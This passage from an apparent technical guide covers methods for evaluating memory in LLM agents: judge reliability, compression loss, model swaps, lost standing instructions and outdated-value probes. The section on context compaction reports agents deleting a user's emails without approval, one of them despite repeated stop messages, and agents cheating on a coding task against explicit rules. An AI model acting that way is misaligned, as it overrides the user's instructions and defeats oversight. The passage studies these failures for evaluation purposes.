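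The first stretch also shows a limit of the store check. The program finds the text "VelvetEssence" even though the note no longer connects the name with cosmetics. "Gold answer in store" therefore means only that the value survives, and a reader may not be able to use it.

Separating wrong values from refusals matters because a user can't easily spot a confident wrong answer. On Spencer's nine-week histories, the most accurate memory system gave a specific wrong answer in 93.9 percent of its errors, compared with 62.7 percent for a system based on vector search. These shares depend on the instructions and on how the scoring program detects refusals. AgingBench requires the answer to be only a name or number, which discourages refusals. Spencer's program searches for phrases such as "don't know", so it counts a reply that admits ignorance and then guesses wrongly as a refusal.

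### Scoring by rule

Rules cost nothing to run and always give the same reply the same score. When they are wrong, it is usually because they reject a correct answer for its form. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that rejects "$4.00" because it accepts only "4".

Zhu and colleagues measured how often their scoring rules made mistakes by rechecking every answer in the main experiments. Gpt-4o judged the doubtful cases, such as replies that the rules had marked wrong although they shared words with the gold answer. The rules had rejected a correct answer in 0.26 percent of all cases and accepted a wrong one in 0.04 percent. For one memory system on 18 timelines, which produces about 4,140 answers, that is roughly 11 answers wrongly rejected and 2 wrongly accepted. The recheck would miss a correct reply that shares no words with the gold answer, but such replies should be rare when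 the gold answers are invented names and numbers.

The alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the question, the gold answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is correct. A judge can recognize a paraphrase, but it may also accept wrong answers. LoCoMo's judge accepted up to 63 percent of deliberately wrong answers when Penfield Labs tested it. LoCoMo's answer key also contains errors, which are a separate problem.

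A generous judge does more than raise every score. Suppose it rejects a share $m$ of correct answers and accepts a share $a$ of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is $A$, the measured accuracy is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)A + a(1-A)$$

Any change in true accuracy therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-m-a$. With $m = 0$ and $a = 0.628$, a fall from 90 percent to 50 percent would appear on the aging curve as a fall from 96 percent to 81 percent, hiding most of the memory degradation. The calculation assumes that the judge accepts all kinds of wrong answers at the same rate, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

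### When a test needs a judge

Scoring rules work better when the answer is a name or number. They fail when a good reply can take many forms, as with a film recommendation, a project summary or a to-do list. *From Recall to Forgetting* describes a Memora example in which a user adds three tasks over several sessions, removes two, and later asks for the current list. The remaining task is to prepare lecture materials, but a program searching for those words would reject a reply that reminds the user to get the slides ready for class.

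Memora breaks the judgment into small yes-or-no questions. One set asks whether the reply mentions preparing lecture materials, planning to attend a conference, and visiting the university library, and the expected answers are yes, no and no. Three models from different companies answer each question, and the majority answer feeds into a score that penalizes outdated information. The wording needs care, because a reply that correctly describes the library visit as done still mentions it. It would be safer to ask whether the reply lists the visit as pending.

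Three people checked 100 of these verdicts and agreed with the judges 88.3 percent of the time on average. The researchers deliberately took half of the sample from verdicts on which the judges split two to one. Agreement was 82.7 percent on those and 92 to 96 percent on the unanimous ones. Since most of Memora's verdicts are unanimous, agreement across the whole benchmark is probably somewhat higher than 88.3 percent. The three people agreed with one another 93 to 95 percent of the time.

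High agreement between judges can still hide an error that favours one system. Spencer had DeepSeek v3.2 re-mark 8,985 answers that Claude Sonnet 5 had marked. The two agreed on 87.9 percent, but DeepSeek was much stricter. It rejected 1,029 answers that Claude had accepted, and accepted only 54 that Claude had rejected.

The stricter judge lowered some scores more than others. On the shorter histories, the best memory system fell from 96.8 percent to 84.5 percent, while full context fell only from 97.9 percent to 93.0 percent, turning a near tie into a clear win for full context. Using the same judge for every system doesn't remove this kind of error, because the judge may score some systems' answer styles more harshly than others. Spencer's finding that the early leader falls behind by week 9 held under both judges.

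Three checks cover most of these risks. First, the evaluator can give the judge deliberately wrong answers, which are easy to write for a generated history because the fact graph already lists rivals and outdated values. Second, people should label a sample that includes plenty of split verdicts, without knowing which system wrote each answer. Third, a judge from another model family should rescore all the answers. If this changes the ranking of two systems, the evaluator should report that the comparison depends on the judge.

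### What a run costs

Zhu and colleagues paid between $1 and $18 in API charges to run one memory system with one model on 18 timelines, with ten checkpoints each. The cheapest run used LightMem, which compresses the text before extracting memories from it. The most expensive used A-Mem, which writes a note for every message and revises related notes. Running all ten systems with two models each cost about $117. These figures are lower bounds because they exclude locally run models and calls whose results were already in a shared cache.

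Scoring by rule added nothing to those bills. In Spencer's original study, by contrast, judging took about 15,000 of the 34,076 model calls, more than the 12,700 used for answering. Later checks, including the second judge, added 18,721 calls.

Full context can be the most expensive baseline. At AgingBench's average of roughly 2,400 tokens per session, asking every probe at all ten checkpoints on 18 timelines would mean sending the reader about 280 million tokens. Providers often charge less for repeated text, which lowers the cost because all the probes at a checkpoint share the same history. Running this baseline only at the first and last checkpoints would cut the total to about a fifth.

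## Recall probes: is the fact still there?

A recall probe is a question about a fact the user told the agent once, early in the history, and never changed. The gold answer is the same at every checkpoint, so a missed update can't explain a wrong answer.

### Choosing the facts

A suitable fact has a short, distinctive value that no reader could guess, such as the library number 46912. The user should also have no reason to repeat it, because each repetition would give the memory system another chance to save the number, and the probe would no longer measure how long a single statement lasts.

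How the user mentions the fact also matters. A memory system can easily recognize an announcement like "My library number is 46912" as worth saving, but it gets no such hint when a user gives the number while trying to book a room. Much of what people later need comes up in passing, so a test made only of announcements would probably understate the memory loss.

AgingBench has eight facts per timeline, so each lost fact lowers a timeline's score by 12.5 points, and a single timeline is not enough to compare two systems.

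### Looking in the store as well as at the answer

The reply and the store together give four possible results:

| | Gold answer in the store | Gold answer not in the store |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct reply** | The agent kept the fact and used it | A lucky guess, or a reworded value that the check missed |
| **Wrong reply** | The search or the reader failed | The memory system lost the fact |

At session 50, with gpt-4o-mini, Naive RAG answered 58 percent of AgingBench's fact probes correctly and the self-managed notebook answered 19 percent. All of Naive RAG's errors concerned facts that were still in its store. The notebook had kept only 24 percent of the facts, so missing facts account for at least 76 of its 81 points of error. Better retrieval might therefore help Naive RAG a lot but would do almost nothing for the notebook.

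Even when a text search finds the value in the store, the fact may be unusable. In one AgingBench timeline, the user's budget app is PennyTrack, which integrates with the bank ZephyrBank. By session 50, Mem0's store had a line naming the app and another recording that someone "asked where ZephyrBank is based", but nothing connecting the two. The agent answered with the bank linked to another person's app.

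Text matching therefore tends to overstate how much the agent can use. In a stricter check, the evaluator gives the reader only the stored items that contain the value and repeats the probe. If the reader still can't answer, the value is present but the fact isn't usable. The evaluator can save money by running this check only on probes where the reply was wrong but the text search found the value.

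### Compression loss

Zhu and colleagues define compression loss as the share of planted facts that are no longer in the store at the last checkpoint. Let $F$ be the set of facts, $c_1$ and $c_K$ the first and last checkpoints, and $\mathrm{in}_f(c)$ equal 1 if the value of fact $f$ is in the store at checkpoint $c$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$L = 1 - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \mathrm{in}_f(c_K)$$

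This total splits into facts already missing at the first checkpoint and facts that disappeared later:

$$L = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\bigl(1-\mathrm{in}_f(c_1)\bigr) + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\bigl(\mathrm{in}_f(c_1)-\mathrm{in}_f(c_K)\bigr)$$

If the store holds six of eight facts at session 8 and two at session 50, the loss at session 50 is 0.75. Of that, 0.25 was already present at session 8 and 0.50 came later.

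The first part only approximates the share of facts that the system never wrote, because some may have been written and later lost. If the model rewrites its summary after every session, a fact from session 1 has gone through six more rewrites by session 8. To find out whether the system ever recorded a fact, the evaluator has to check the store right after the session in which the user stated it.

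Compression loss varied widely across the memory systems in AgingBench:

| Memory system | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| LightMem | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Self-managed | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Summarize | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Consolidating | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Naive RAG scores zero by design, which says nothing about whether the agent can find the fact.

The stronger model cut the loss in the self-managed notebook from 0.76 to 0.09, a difference far larger than the variation between timelines (standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.08). There was no sign of improvement in Consolidating, where the loss rose from 0.88 to 0.97, though with 18 timelines that rise could be chance.

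The same total loss can have different causes. With Claude Haiku 5.5, Consolidating also had a loss of 0.88. But the agent answered 91 percent of fact probes correctly at session 8, so the store must have held at least that share of the facts. Later rewriting therefore caused at least 79 of the 88 points of loss. With gpt-4o-mini, accuracy at session 8 was only 52 percent, so at least 40 points were lost later, but up to 48 may have been missing from the start. An engineer would therefore also need to check the early writes.

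*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents that write lessons from past work instead of facts about a user. On a stream of abstract reasoning puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2 percent with a memory that it rewrote in place, compared with 76.6 percent when it kept the raw records of its attempts. Forbidding in-place rewriting recovered 6.8 points. Hiding the existing notes as well while the model wrote new ones raised the recovery to 26.8 points, which suggests that much of the harm came from errors in old notes carrying over into new ones.

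### One brand in two memories

gpt-6-luna wrote a Summarize memory of the same history as the gpt-4o-mini notebook that lost VelvetEssence. Because the models differ, comparing the two memories doesn't show which design is better. The table tracks VelvetEssence through the summary.

| Session | Words in summary | Brand in summary | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 340 | Yes | VelvetEssence |
| 12 | 491 | Yes | VelvetEssence |
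| 16 | 717 | Yes | VelvetEssence |
| 20 | 893 | Yes | VelvetEssence |
| 25 | 1,057 | Yes | VelvetEssence |
| 30 | 1,255 | Yes | VelvetEssence |
| 35 | 1,470 | No | Not specified |
| 40 | 1,683 | No | Not specified |
| 45 | 1,776 | No | PrismAura |
| 50 | 1,943 | No | Has no such information |

At session 8, the line about the brand began at word 136 of the 340-word summary. Text was then added in front of it, and by session 30 it began at word 1,164 of 1,255. In sessions 31 to 35, every rewrite was over the word limit even after the model's second try, so the program cut 159 to 630 words from the end each time. At session 30, there were only about 90 words from the start of the line to the end of the summary, so even the smallest cut would probably have removed it.

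The model kept the brand through every rewrite up to session 30. The program that enforces the limit removes whatever comes last, and it probably removed the brand. By session 50, the only line about skincare left in the summary was about how much water a niece drinks.

The brand disappeared from the notebook in a single update, after session 24, when the model deleted 86 notes. The model was instructed to delete what was no longer true, but nothing in the history could have made 86 notes false in one session.

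Compression loss is the same in both cases because the brand is missing at session 50, but the repairs are different. The summary needs a better way to get under its limit, and the notebook needs protection against mass deletion. An evaluator can catch both problems by logging the store's size after every session, along with the number of notes deleted and words cut.

*Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression* (Inhar, 2026) argues for dividing memory into modules so that an update affects few of the answers the agent could already give. The notebook is divided into separate notes, but this protects old facts only if each update changes few notes.

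Another safeguard is to test a change before it replaces the original records. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge each proposed merge under three prompts, covering whether the facts survive, whether future questions could still be answered, and whether anything is missing or contradictory. A merge is accepted only if at least two of the three verdicts are favourable and it passes checks on retrieval and length. An audit of 100 accepted merges found no losses, which puts the true loss rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. However, these merges shrank the store by only 1.42 percent. Of the audited operations that deleted records by their estimated usefulness, 64 to 84 percent destroyed evidence needed to answer later questions.

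### Replacing the internal model

To measure the damage from a change of internal model, Zhu and colleagues use a paired run:

1. Model A writes the memory up to session 30.
2. In the control run, A continues. In the event run, model B takes over the same store and does all further writing.
3. Model A answers the probes in both runs, so that a change in reading ability can't affect the result.
4. At session 50, the evaluator checks which facts remain in each store.

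Event loss counts only the facts that were in the store at the first checkpoint, written here as $F^1$:

$$E = \frac{1}{|F^1|}\sum_{f \in F^1}\bigl(\mathrm{in}_f^{\text{control}}(c_K)-\mathrm{in}_f^{\text{event}}(c_K)\bigr)$$

Suppose the store held six facts at session 8. If three remain at session 50 in the control run and two in the event run, event loss is 1/6, or about 0.17. Without the control run, an evaluator would attribute all four missing facts to the change of model, although three would have disappeared anyway.

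Zhu and colleagues swapped gpt-4o-mini and gpt-6-luna in both directions:

| Memory system | gpt-4o-mini replaced by gpt-6-luna | gpt-6-luna replaced by gpt-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Self-managed | -0.21 | 0.18 |
| Summarize | -0.03 | 0.24 |
| Consolidating | 0.07 | -0.01 |
| Mem0 | -0.01 | 0.01 |

A negative value means that the event run kept more facts than the control. When gpt-6-luna took over gpt-4o-mini's notebook, the share of early facts still there at session 50 was 21 percentage points higher than when gpt-4o-mini continued. This is because gpt-6-luna deleted less after the switch, not because it recovered facts that were already gone.

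The results behind these averages vary a good deal between timelines. The notebook's -0.21 has a standard deviation of 0.30 over 18 timelines, which gives a standard error of about 0.07, so the benefit is unlikely to be due to chance. Summarize's 0.24 is less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.50 and a standard error of about 0.12.

A value near zero can also mean that there was little left to lose. Consolidating with gpt-6-luna lost 97 percent of the facts without any change of model, so replacing the model could hardly have increased the loss. Facts lost between sessions 8 and 30 also dilute the measure, because they stay in the denominator although the event couldn't have affected them. An evaluator who mainly wants to measure the event's effect could count only facts that were in the store just before it.

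A newer model can lose more facts than an older one when it writes the memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30 percent of the facts when it wrote a Consolidating memory throughout, while Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 88 percent. When Haiku 5.5 took over a memory built by Haiku 4.5, event loss was 0.64. Zhu and colleagues found that most rewritten memories move toward the level the new model reaches on its own, whether that is better or worse. The new model's loss in its own runs is therefore a useful warning before a switch.

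### When the new model also reads the memory

A real upgrade usually changes the reader as well. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends treating an upgrade as a migration: test the new model on the old store, rebuild the search indexes completely, and keep the source history where policy allows. Embeddings from different models generally aren't comparable, so a search could fail after a change of embedding model even though every fact is still in the store. Rebuilding the indexes guards against this failure, which event loss can't detect.

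Two models can also read the same record differently. In *Memory Canonicalization*, Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026) gave 176 invented memory notes to three models from different families and compared the factual claims in their responses. Agreement averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewriting the notes to remove ambiguity raised it to 0.74, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

This experiment measured drift in interpretation, not the loss of stored facts. It didn't compare repeated answers from the same model, so it can't show how much of the disagreement comes from changing models. The null result on rewriting is weak evidence because the experiment could reliably detect only improvements of about 0.03 or more.

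For an upgrade test, the simplest approach is to add a run in which the new model answers from the old store. Comparing its answers with the old model's answers from the same store shows the effect of reading alone, while the paired run shows the effect of writing.

### Standing instructions

Users also give agents standing instructions, such as "ask me before you delete anything". These resemble recall facts, since the user states each one once and never withdraws it. But the agent has to remember the instruction when it applies, without being asked to repeat it.

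These rules can disappear during context compaction, when the software replaces an overlong conversation with a summary. Compaction can happen within one session, but it is the same kind of rewriting that erodes long-term memory.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue says that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists the case with one news report and attributes the explanation to Yue. Compaction may not fully explain the failure, because the agent also carried on after several new messages telling it to stop.

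Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using a simulated inbox and the model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, when it received a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. Because that message is also a difference between the two phases, a better comparison is with runs that started from the same summaries but in which the user repeated the rule. In those runs, the agent deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions.

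The experiment also shows why an evaluator should score retention and compliance separately. The rule was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries, but the agent deleted emails in only 28 of those sessions, so counting deletions alone would have missed the other 47 losses. The agent also deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the rule survived, and checking only the summaries would have missed those violations.

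### Planting an instruction as a recall item

A long history can include a rule in much the same way as a library number:

1. The user states the rule once, in an early session, and makes clear that it applies from then on.
2. At each checkpoint, a judge decides whether the store still contains the rule. A text search won't work well because a summary can reword it. "User is careful with email" shouldn't count, since it doesn't tell the agent to ask first.
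3. On a copy of the store, the agent receives a task that tempts it to break the rule, such as clearing out duplicate emails with a simulated delete tool. The evaluator records whether it asks first.
4. The evaluator repeats the task with no rule in the history, and again with the rule restated just before the task.

The last step matters because some agents ask before deleting anyway. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure called effective retention:

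$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{c_{\text{compacted}}-c_{\text{no rule}}}{c_{\text{restated}}-c_{\text{no rule}}}$$

Each $c$ is the share of runs where the agent complies. If an agent asks first in 40 percent of runs without the rule, 90 percent when the user has just restated it and 50 percent after compaction, effective retention is 0.2, much lower than the raw compliance rate of 0.5. Wang and colleagues measure compliance mainly with two-option questions about what to do next, which need fewer resources than simulated tasks but are less like real use.

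Their main experiments insert 15 different rules into conversations of about 100,000 tokens. On average, only 17 percent of the rules survived compaction. Most methods were more likely to keep a rule that came near the end of the conversation. Wording also mattered, as prefacing a rule with "This is an important constraint:" raised one method's retention from 9 to 22 percent. A test should therefore keep the wording fixed across systems or use several wordings for each rule.

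Compaction appears to lose fewer constraints in real coding sessions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 sessions in which people worked with a coding agent and found that compaction dropped 19 percent of 269 user constraints. A second judge put the figure at 24.5 percent. Wang and colleagues insert rules into unrelated material, whereas many real constraints describe what the agent is building, which probably explains part of the difference. Compaction dropped only 6 percent of product requirements, compared with 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of instructions about what to leave alone.

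Losses also accumulate. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules and the tenth omitted 1.9, even though the summarization prompt asked the model to preserve constraints. Once a rule is missing from one summary, it can't be restored in the next. The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the missing rules didn't start it.

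Storing rules separately from the summary can prevent most of this loss. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message, copy any standing instruction into a separate list, and attach that list after compaction. Retention rose above 90 percent in all three settings, and compliance rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent.

Some products offer a separate place for instructions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, its coding agent Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction, but an instruction given only in conversation can disappear. A test of such an agent should plant one rule in the file and another in conversation, because the two can survive at very different rates. The file only guides the model, so for rules that must always hold, Anthropic recommends a program that blocks any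 action that would break them.

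## Revision probes: does the agent use the current value?

A revision probe is a question about something that has changed since the user first mentioned it. An agent can fail it without forgetting anything, because its memory store may contain the current answer along with several outdated ones.

### Building the probe

AgingBench's question about the coworking space shows the basic recipe:

1. Choose an attribute that has one value at a time.
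2. Write a version chain and spread it over the history. The user announces each new value without mentioning the old one.
3. At every checkpoint, ask "What is my current coworking space?"
4. Ask a question of the same form about an attribute that never changes, such as "Who is my current nutritionist?"

The question shouldn't contain any of the values. A search for "coworking space" matches every version about equally well, so the wording doesn't help the agent find the latest one.

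Requiring one value at a time can exclude most facts in a dataset. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests for outdated retrieval using Wikidata records about real people and organizations. Of 5,839 facts, only 900 had a single value in every year, and 892 of those changed at least once. A person with two employers has no single current employer, so a program can't mark either answer as outdated.

Values can also come back. If the user moves from QuirkHub to ZenCubicle and back, "QuirkHub" is both an old version and the right answer, so the scoring program should compare the reply with the current value before it looks for old ones.

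People also shorten names after introducing them, which makes updates harder to recognize. Murshed tested a memory that overwrites a stored statement when a sufficiently similar one arrives. The current value came first in the search results for 85.9 percent of questions when every statement used the full name, such as "Marcelo Ebrard", but for 51.3 percent when every later statement used a short form, such as "Ebrard". Short names also make searching harder, so even a memory with perfect matching fell from 97.9 to 82.7 percent. But most of the larger drop came from failures to match statements about the same fact. A test in which the user always repeats the full name will therefore overestimate how well memory systems that match on wording handle updates.

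Some changes remove a value without replacing it. About a fifth of the memory operations in Memora's histories are deletions, as when a user drops a task from a list. AgingBench has no such case, but one is easy to add. For example, the user could give up the coworking space, and the gold answer would become "none".

### What the never-updated control rules out

If an agent gives the wrong coworking space but the right nutritionist, it is unlikely to be misreading questions that contain the word "current" or to have lost most of what the user said.

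Zhu and colleagues varied the number of versions in 200-session histories, with gpt-6-luna as the reader. The table shows accuracy on the current value at session 200.

| Versions per attribute | Naive RAG | Full context |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 94% |
| 10 | 96% | 97% |
| 20 | 53% | 94% |
| 30 | 32% | 83% |

Accuracy on the controls stayed between 96 and 100 percent, so the decline came from the updates, not the length of the history. Naive RAG's accuracy fell sharply between 10 and 20 versions. One search returns ten rounds, so with a longer chain the latest version may not be among them. Full context can't fail in that way, and it held up much better. Its drop to 83 percent is also less certain, because 12 timelines with three revised attributes each give only 36 answers, and 11 points is four of them.

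The control differs from the revised attribute in both age and number of updates. The user names the nutritionist once, in session 5, but may have named the current coworking space a session or two before the checkpoint. An agent that remembers only recent sessions would pass the revision probe and fail the control. To separate the effects of age and updates, an evaluator can add a second control fact that the user states once, late in the history.

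### The stale rate

The stale rate is the share of revised attributes for which the agent answers with a version other than the current one. If $V$ is the set of revised attributes and $c_K$ is the last checkpoint, then

$$S = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\mathrm{old}_v(c_K)$$

where $\mathrm{old}_v(c_K)$ is 1 if the reply about attribute $v$ is wrong and names an earlier version, and 0 otherwise. AgingBench has three revised attributes per timeline, so each figure below summarizes 54 answers from 18 timelines. The last column repeats the compression loss for comparison.

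| Memory system | Stale rate, gpt-4o-mini | Stale rate, gpt-6-luna | Compression loss, gpt-6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| A-Mem | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Naive RAG | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Summarize | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| SimpleMem | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Self-managed | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Consolidating | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.97 |

Agents often give outdated answers when their memory keeps every version of a value. With MemoryOS, the agent gave an old value about 47 times out of 54 with one model and 46 times with the other. When memory was consolidated, the agent gave an old value only about twice with gpt-6-luna, but it lost nearly all the facts that never changed.

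The self-managed notebook and SimpleMem, which extracts short memory units and plans its searches, both avoided the trade-off with gpt-6-luna, with low stale rates and few lost facts. In both systems the model writes the memory, so a better model can record that one value has replaced another. In Naive RAG the model only reads the memory, and changing the model made almost no difference.

AgingBench's schedule also partly explains Consolidating's result. The revised attributes change so often that the current value is usually very recent, which suits a memory that keeps the latest session word for word. A user who moved once, 40 sessions ago, would be a harder test for this system. A better schedule would include some attributes that change often and others that change once, early on.

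A low stale rate doesn't by itself mean the agent is up to date. An agent that always replies "unknown" has a stale rate of zero, and so does one that has lost the attribute. The stale rate needs to appear next to accuracy on the same probes, so readers can see how many of the remaining answers were right.

### Choosing the latest value within one prompt

An agent can give an outdated answer because the current value never reached the reader, or because the reader had both the old and current values and picked the old one. Two studies isolate the second problem by putting every value in a single prompt.

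Wang and Sun used 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", and gave each between 3 and 400 values in shuffled order. The model had to report the latest value in every category. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of points. Accuracy fell more slowly for larger models.

With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest update. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream, and at the highest loads the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

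Longer streams also mean longer prompts, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. Every stream covered all 46 categories, with 125 or 350 updates each, but the number of categories the model had to track and report varied. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was nearly perfect with two categories and below 5 percent with all 46, a difference that prompt length can't explain.

Inserting an instruction to forget all previous updates to a category raised the models' accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange worked better. In it, the assistant had already reported the values so far, and the remaining updates followed as a new task. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The method leads the model to discount everything before the break,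 so it would be a poor fit for an agent that still needs older information.

Chattaraj and Raj gave 39 models streams with 3 to 300 values per category and asked for the first value as well as the latest. Average accuracy on both questions started at about 94 percent, but at 300 values per category it fell to 25 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the latest.

Old values therefore interfered with new ones more than new values interfered with old ones, the reverse of the usual finding in people. All 39 models showed this pattern, but the size of the gap varied widely. On a combined scale for all levels, with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest values, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186 and 22.

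The two studies differ on where in the stream the wrong values came from. Chattaraj and Raj found that only 0.2 percent of errors on the latest-value question were invented values. At the lowest load, most wrong values in their data came from near the start of the stream, and they shifted toward the middle as updates accumulated. Wang and Sun instead found them next to the latest value. Different models and different ways of sorting errors may explain the difference, which gives evaluators a reason to record which version the agent gave. Many answers from the start of the chain suggest that the agent is keeping the first value it received, while answers from just before the current version suggest that it missed the last update.

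Both studies test recall from a prompt rather than from a memory kept across sessions. The values carry no dates, and the model reports many categories at once. Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025, and Chattaraj and Raj tested no models from the GPT-6 generation. AgingBench's full-context runs used a newer model and asked one question at a time, and accuracy was still 83 percent with 30 versions. The collapse to near zero is therefore a reason to be wary of undated lists of competing values, but it shouldn't be used to predict how agents will perform.

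### Retrieving an old value and choosing it

Murshed adds the search step. In one example, the store contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and a later entry, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". The question asks which team Sagan currently plays for. Both entries contain his name, so a search by similarity to the question does not favor the newer one.

Murshed classifies the top result as current, stale (the right fact with an outdated value) or a miss (a different fact). On 468 test facts, an ordinary embedding search returned a stale result first 53.0 percent of the time, a current one 46.4 percent of the time and a miss only 0.6 percent of the time.

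Sorting the top two search results by date raised the share of questions with the current value in first place from 46.4 to 92.5 percent, but it did not always make answers more accurate. When Qwen2.5 14B read the top five results without dates, sorting lowered its accuracy from 55.8 to 32.9 percent. GLM-4.6 gained 6.6 points, far less than the improvement in the search. When Murshed reversed the order of the results for Qwen, sorting by date raised its accuracy by 13.9 points, so Qwen apparently gave more weight to lines near the end.

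A more controlled comparison shows how much the lower-ranked results matter. Murshed built two memories that ranked the same statement first, whether correct or incorrect, on each of 468 questions. One kept old versions, which filled some of the lower ranks, while the other overwrote them.

| Reader | Dates shown | Old versions kept | Old versions overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 32.7% | 98.3% |
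| GLM-4.6 | No | 68.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | Yes | 95.7% | 97.2% |

Because the top result was identical, only the lower-ranked results could have caused the difference. A test that checks only the top result would have scored the two memories equally. Murshed therefore also reports contamination@5, the share of questions for which the top five results contain both a current and a stale version. Contamination@5 was 99.8 percent for the memory that kept old versions and zero for the other.

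Adding the year to each statement nearly eliminated the gap. If a memory system keeps old versions, showing their dates to the reader is an easy fix, as long as the dates are reliable.

Still, marking the order of statements doesn't always work. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) used numbered statements and told the model that higher numbers replace lower ones. On 100 questions from the memory benchmark by Hu and colleagues, the search found the newest relevant statement every time, but the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 45 percent with about four retrieved statements to 32 percent with about 34.

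Most of the errors were on the 74 questions that had an older, conflicting statement. For these, the researchers built pairs of four-statement prompts. One prompt in each pair contained the current statement and three unrelated ones, and the other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete one. Including the obsolete statement cut accuracy from 100 to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 100 to 87.8 percent for Qwen3 14B. In all 50 cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model gave the obsolete value.

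These models had the right answer and an explicit rule for finding it in view, so they failed by choosing the wrong value. But the obsolete values often matched general knowledge. In one case, the older statement correctly says that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the newer one says that Thomas Kyd did. The models may have chosen the obsolete values because they matched what the models had learned in training, not because they were older. Invented names, like those in AgingBench, avoid this problem.

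An evaluator can separate the two failures by saving the text the reader received with each probe. If that text lacks the current value, a better reader can't help. If it contains both the current value and an old one, the reader used the wrong one, and dates or clearer labels might help. Zhu and colleagues found that the current value often didn't reach the reader in memories that keep every version.

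### Recognizing that one value replaces another

Retiring old values when new ones arrive would prevent both failures. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) tested this in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* by inspecting the memory text before any model answered. Their system gives each changeable fact a label, such as "Alex's standup time", and a new value with the same label retires the old one. Outdated values appeared in 70.3 percent of 1,200 prompts when the system ignored the labels, and in none when the labels were correct.

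If an update is mistakenly given a new label, the old value stays active. When this happened to 20 percent of updates, 37 percent of prompts contained an outdated value. If an update is given the label of a different fact, it retires a value that is still true. At the same 20 percent rate, this error removed the current value for 22.5 percent of requests.

The stale rate wouldn't reveal the second error, because the agent no longer knows the answer and has no old version to give. Controls that were never updated can reveal it. If the user's nutritionist disappears from memory after a change of dentist, the system has probably confused the two.

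Language models were poor at this labelling. Deng and Sinchaisri compared four small models with a simple rule on reworded messages. The models labelled at least 98 percent of the facts that needed a label, while the rule labelled only 81 percent. But with the rule, 78 percent of prompts contained the current value and no outdated or misattributed one, compared with 56 to 64 percent with the models. The rule sometimes missed an update but never gave one the wrong label.

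Those tests had a fixed list of attributes. On 32 LongMemEval questions without such a list, the models gave the old and new statements the same label in at most two cases. The models and the sample were small, so this is limited evidence about the best current systems, but it suggests that a test with a fixed list of attributes is easier than real conversation.

An outdated value in the prompt doesn't always lead to an outdated answer. In one set of 240 requests, 154 prompts contained an old value. A 7-billion-parameter model repeated an old value in 45 replies, and a 3-billion-parameter model did so in 67. Checking only the prompts would therefore overstate the harm, but the replies alone wouldn't reveal which prompts contained an old value and happened to get a correct answer.

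Real memory products can also record an update but fail to use it in search. Murshed tested several of them on 150 facts. Graphiti, which stores facts as a graph, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search ignored the marks. It ranked the current value first for only 34.7 percent of questions. Moving valid facts to the top of the results raised this to 83.3 percent and increased the reader model's accuracy from 59.3 to 89.3 percent.

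More aggressive editing can delete unrelated facts. Murshed also rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a language model keeps, rewrites or deletes related facts whenever a new one arrives. The reader answered 98.0 percent of questions correctly when GLM-4.6 made these decisions and 86.7 percent when Qwen2.5 14B did. With Qwen, the search no longer returned any version, old or new, of 13.3 percent of facts. Qwen had deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention.

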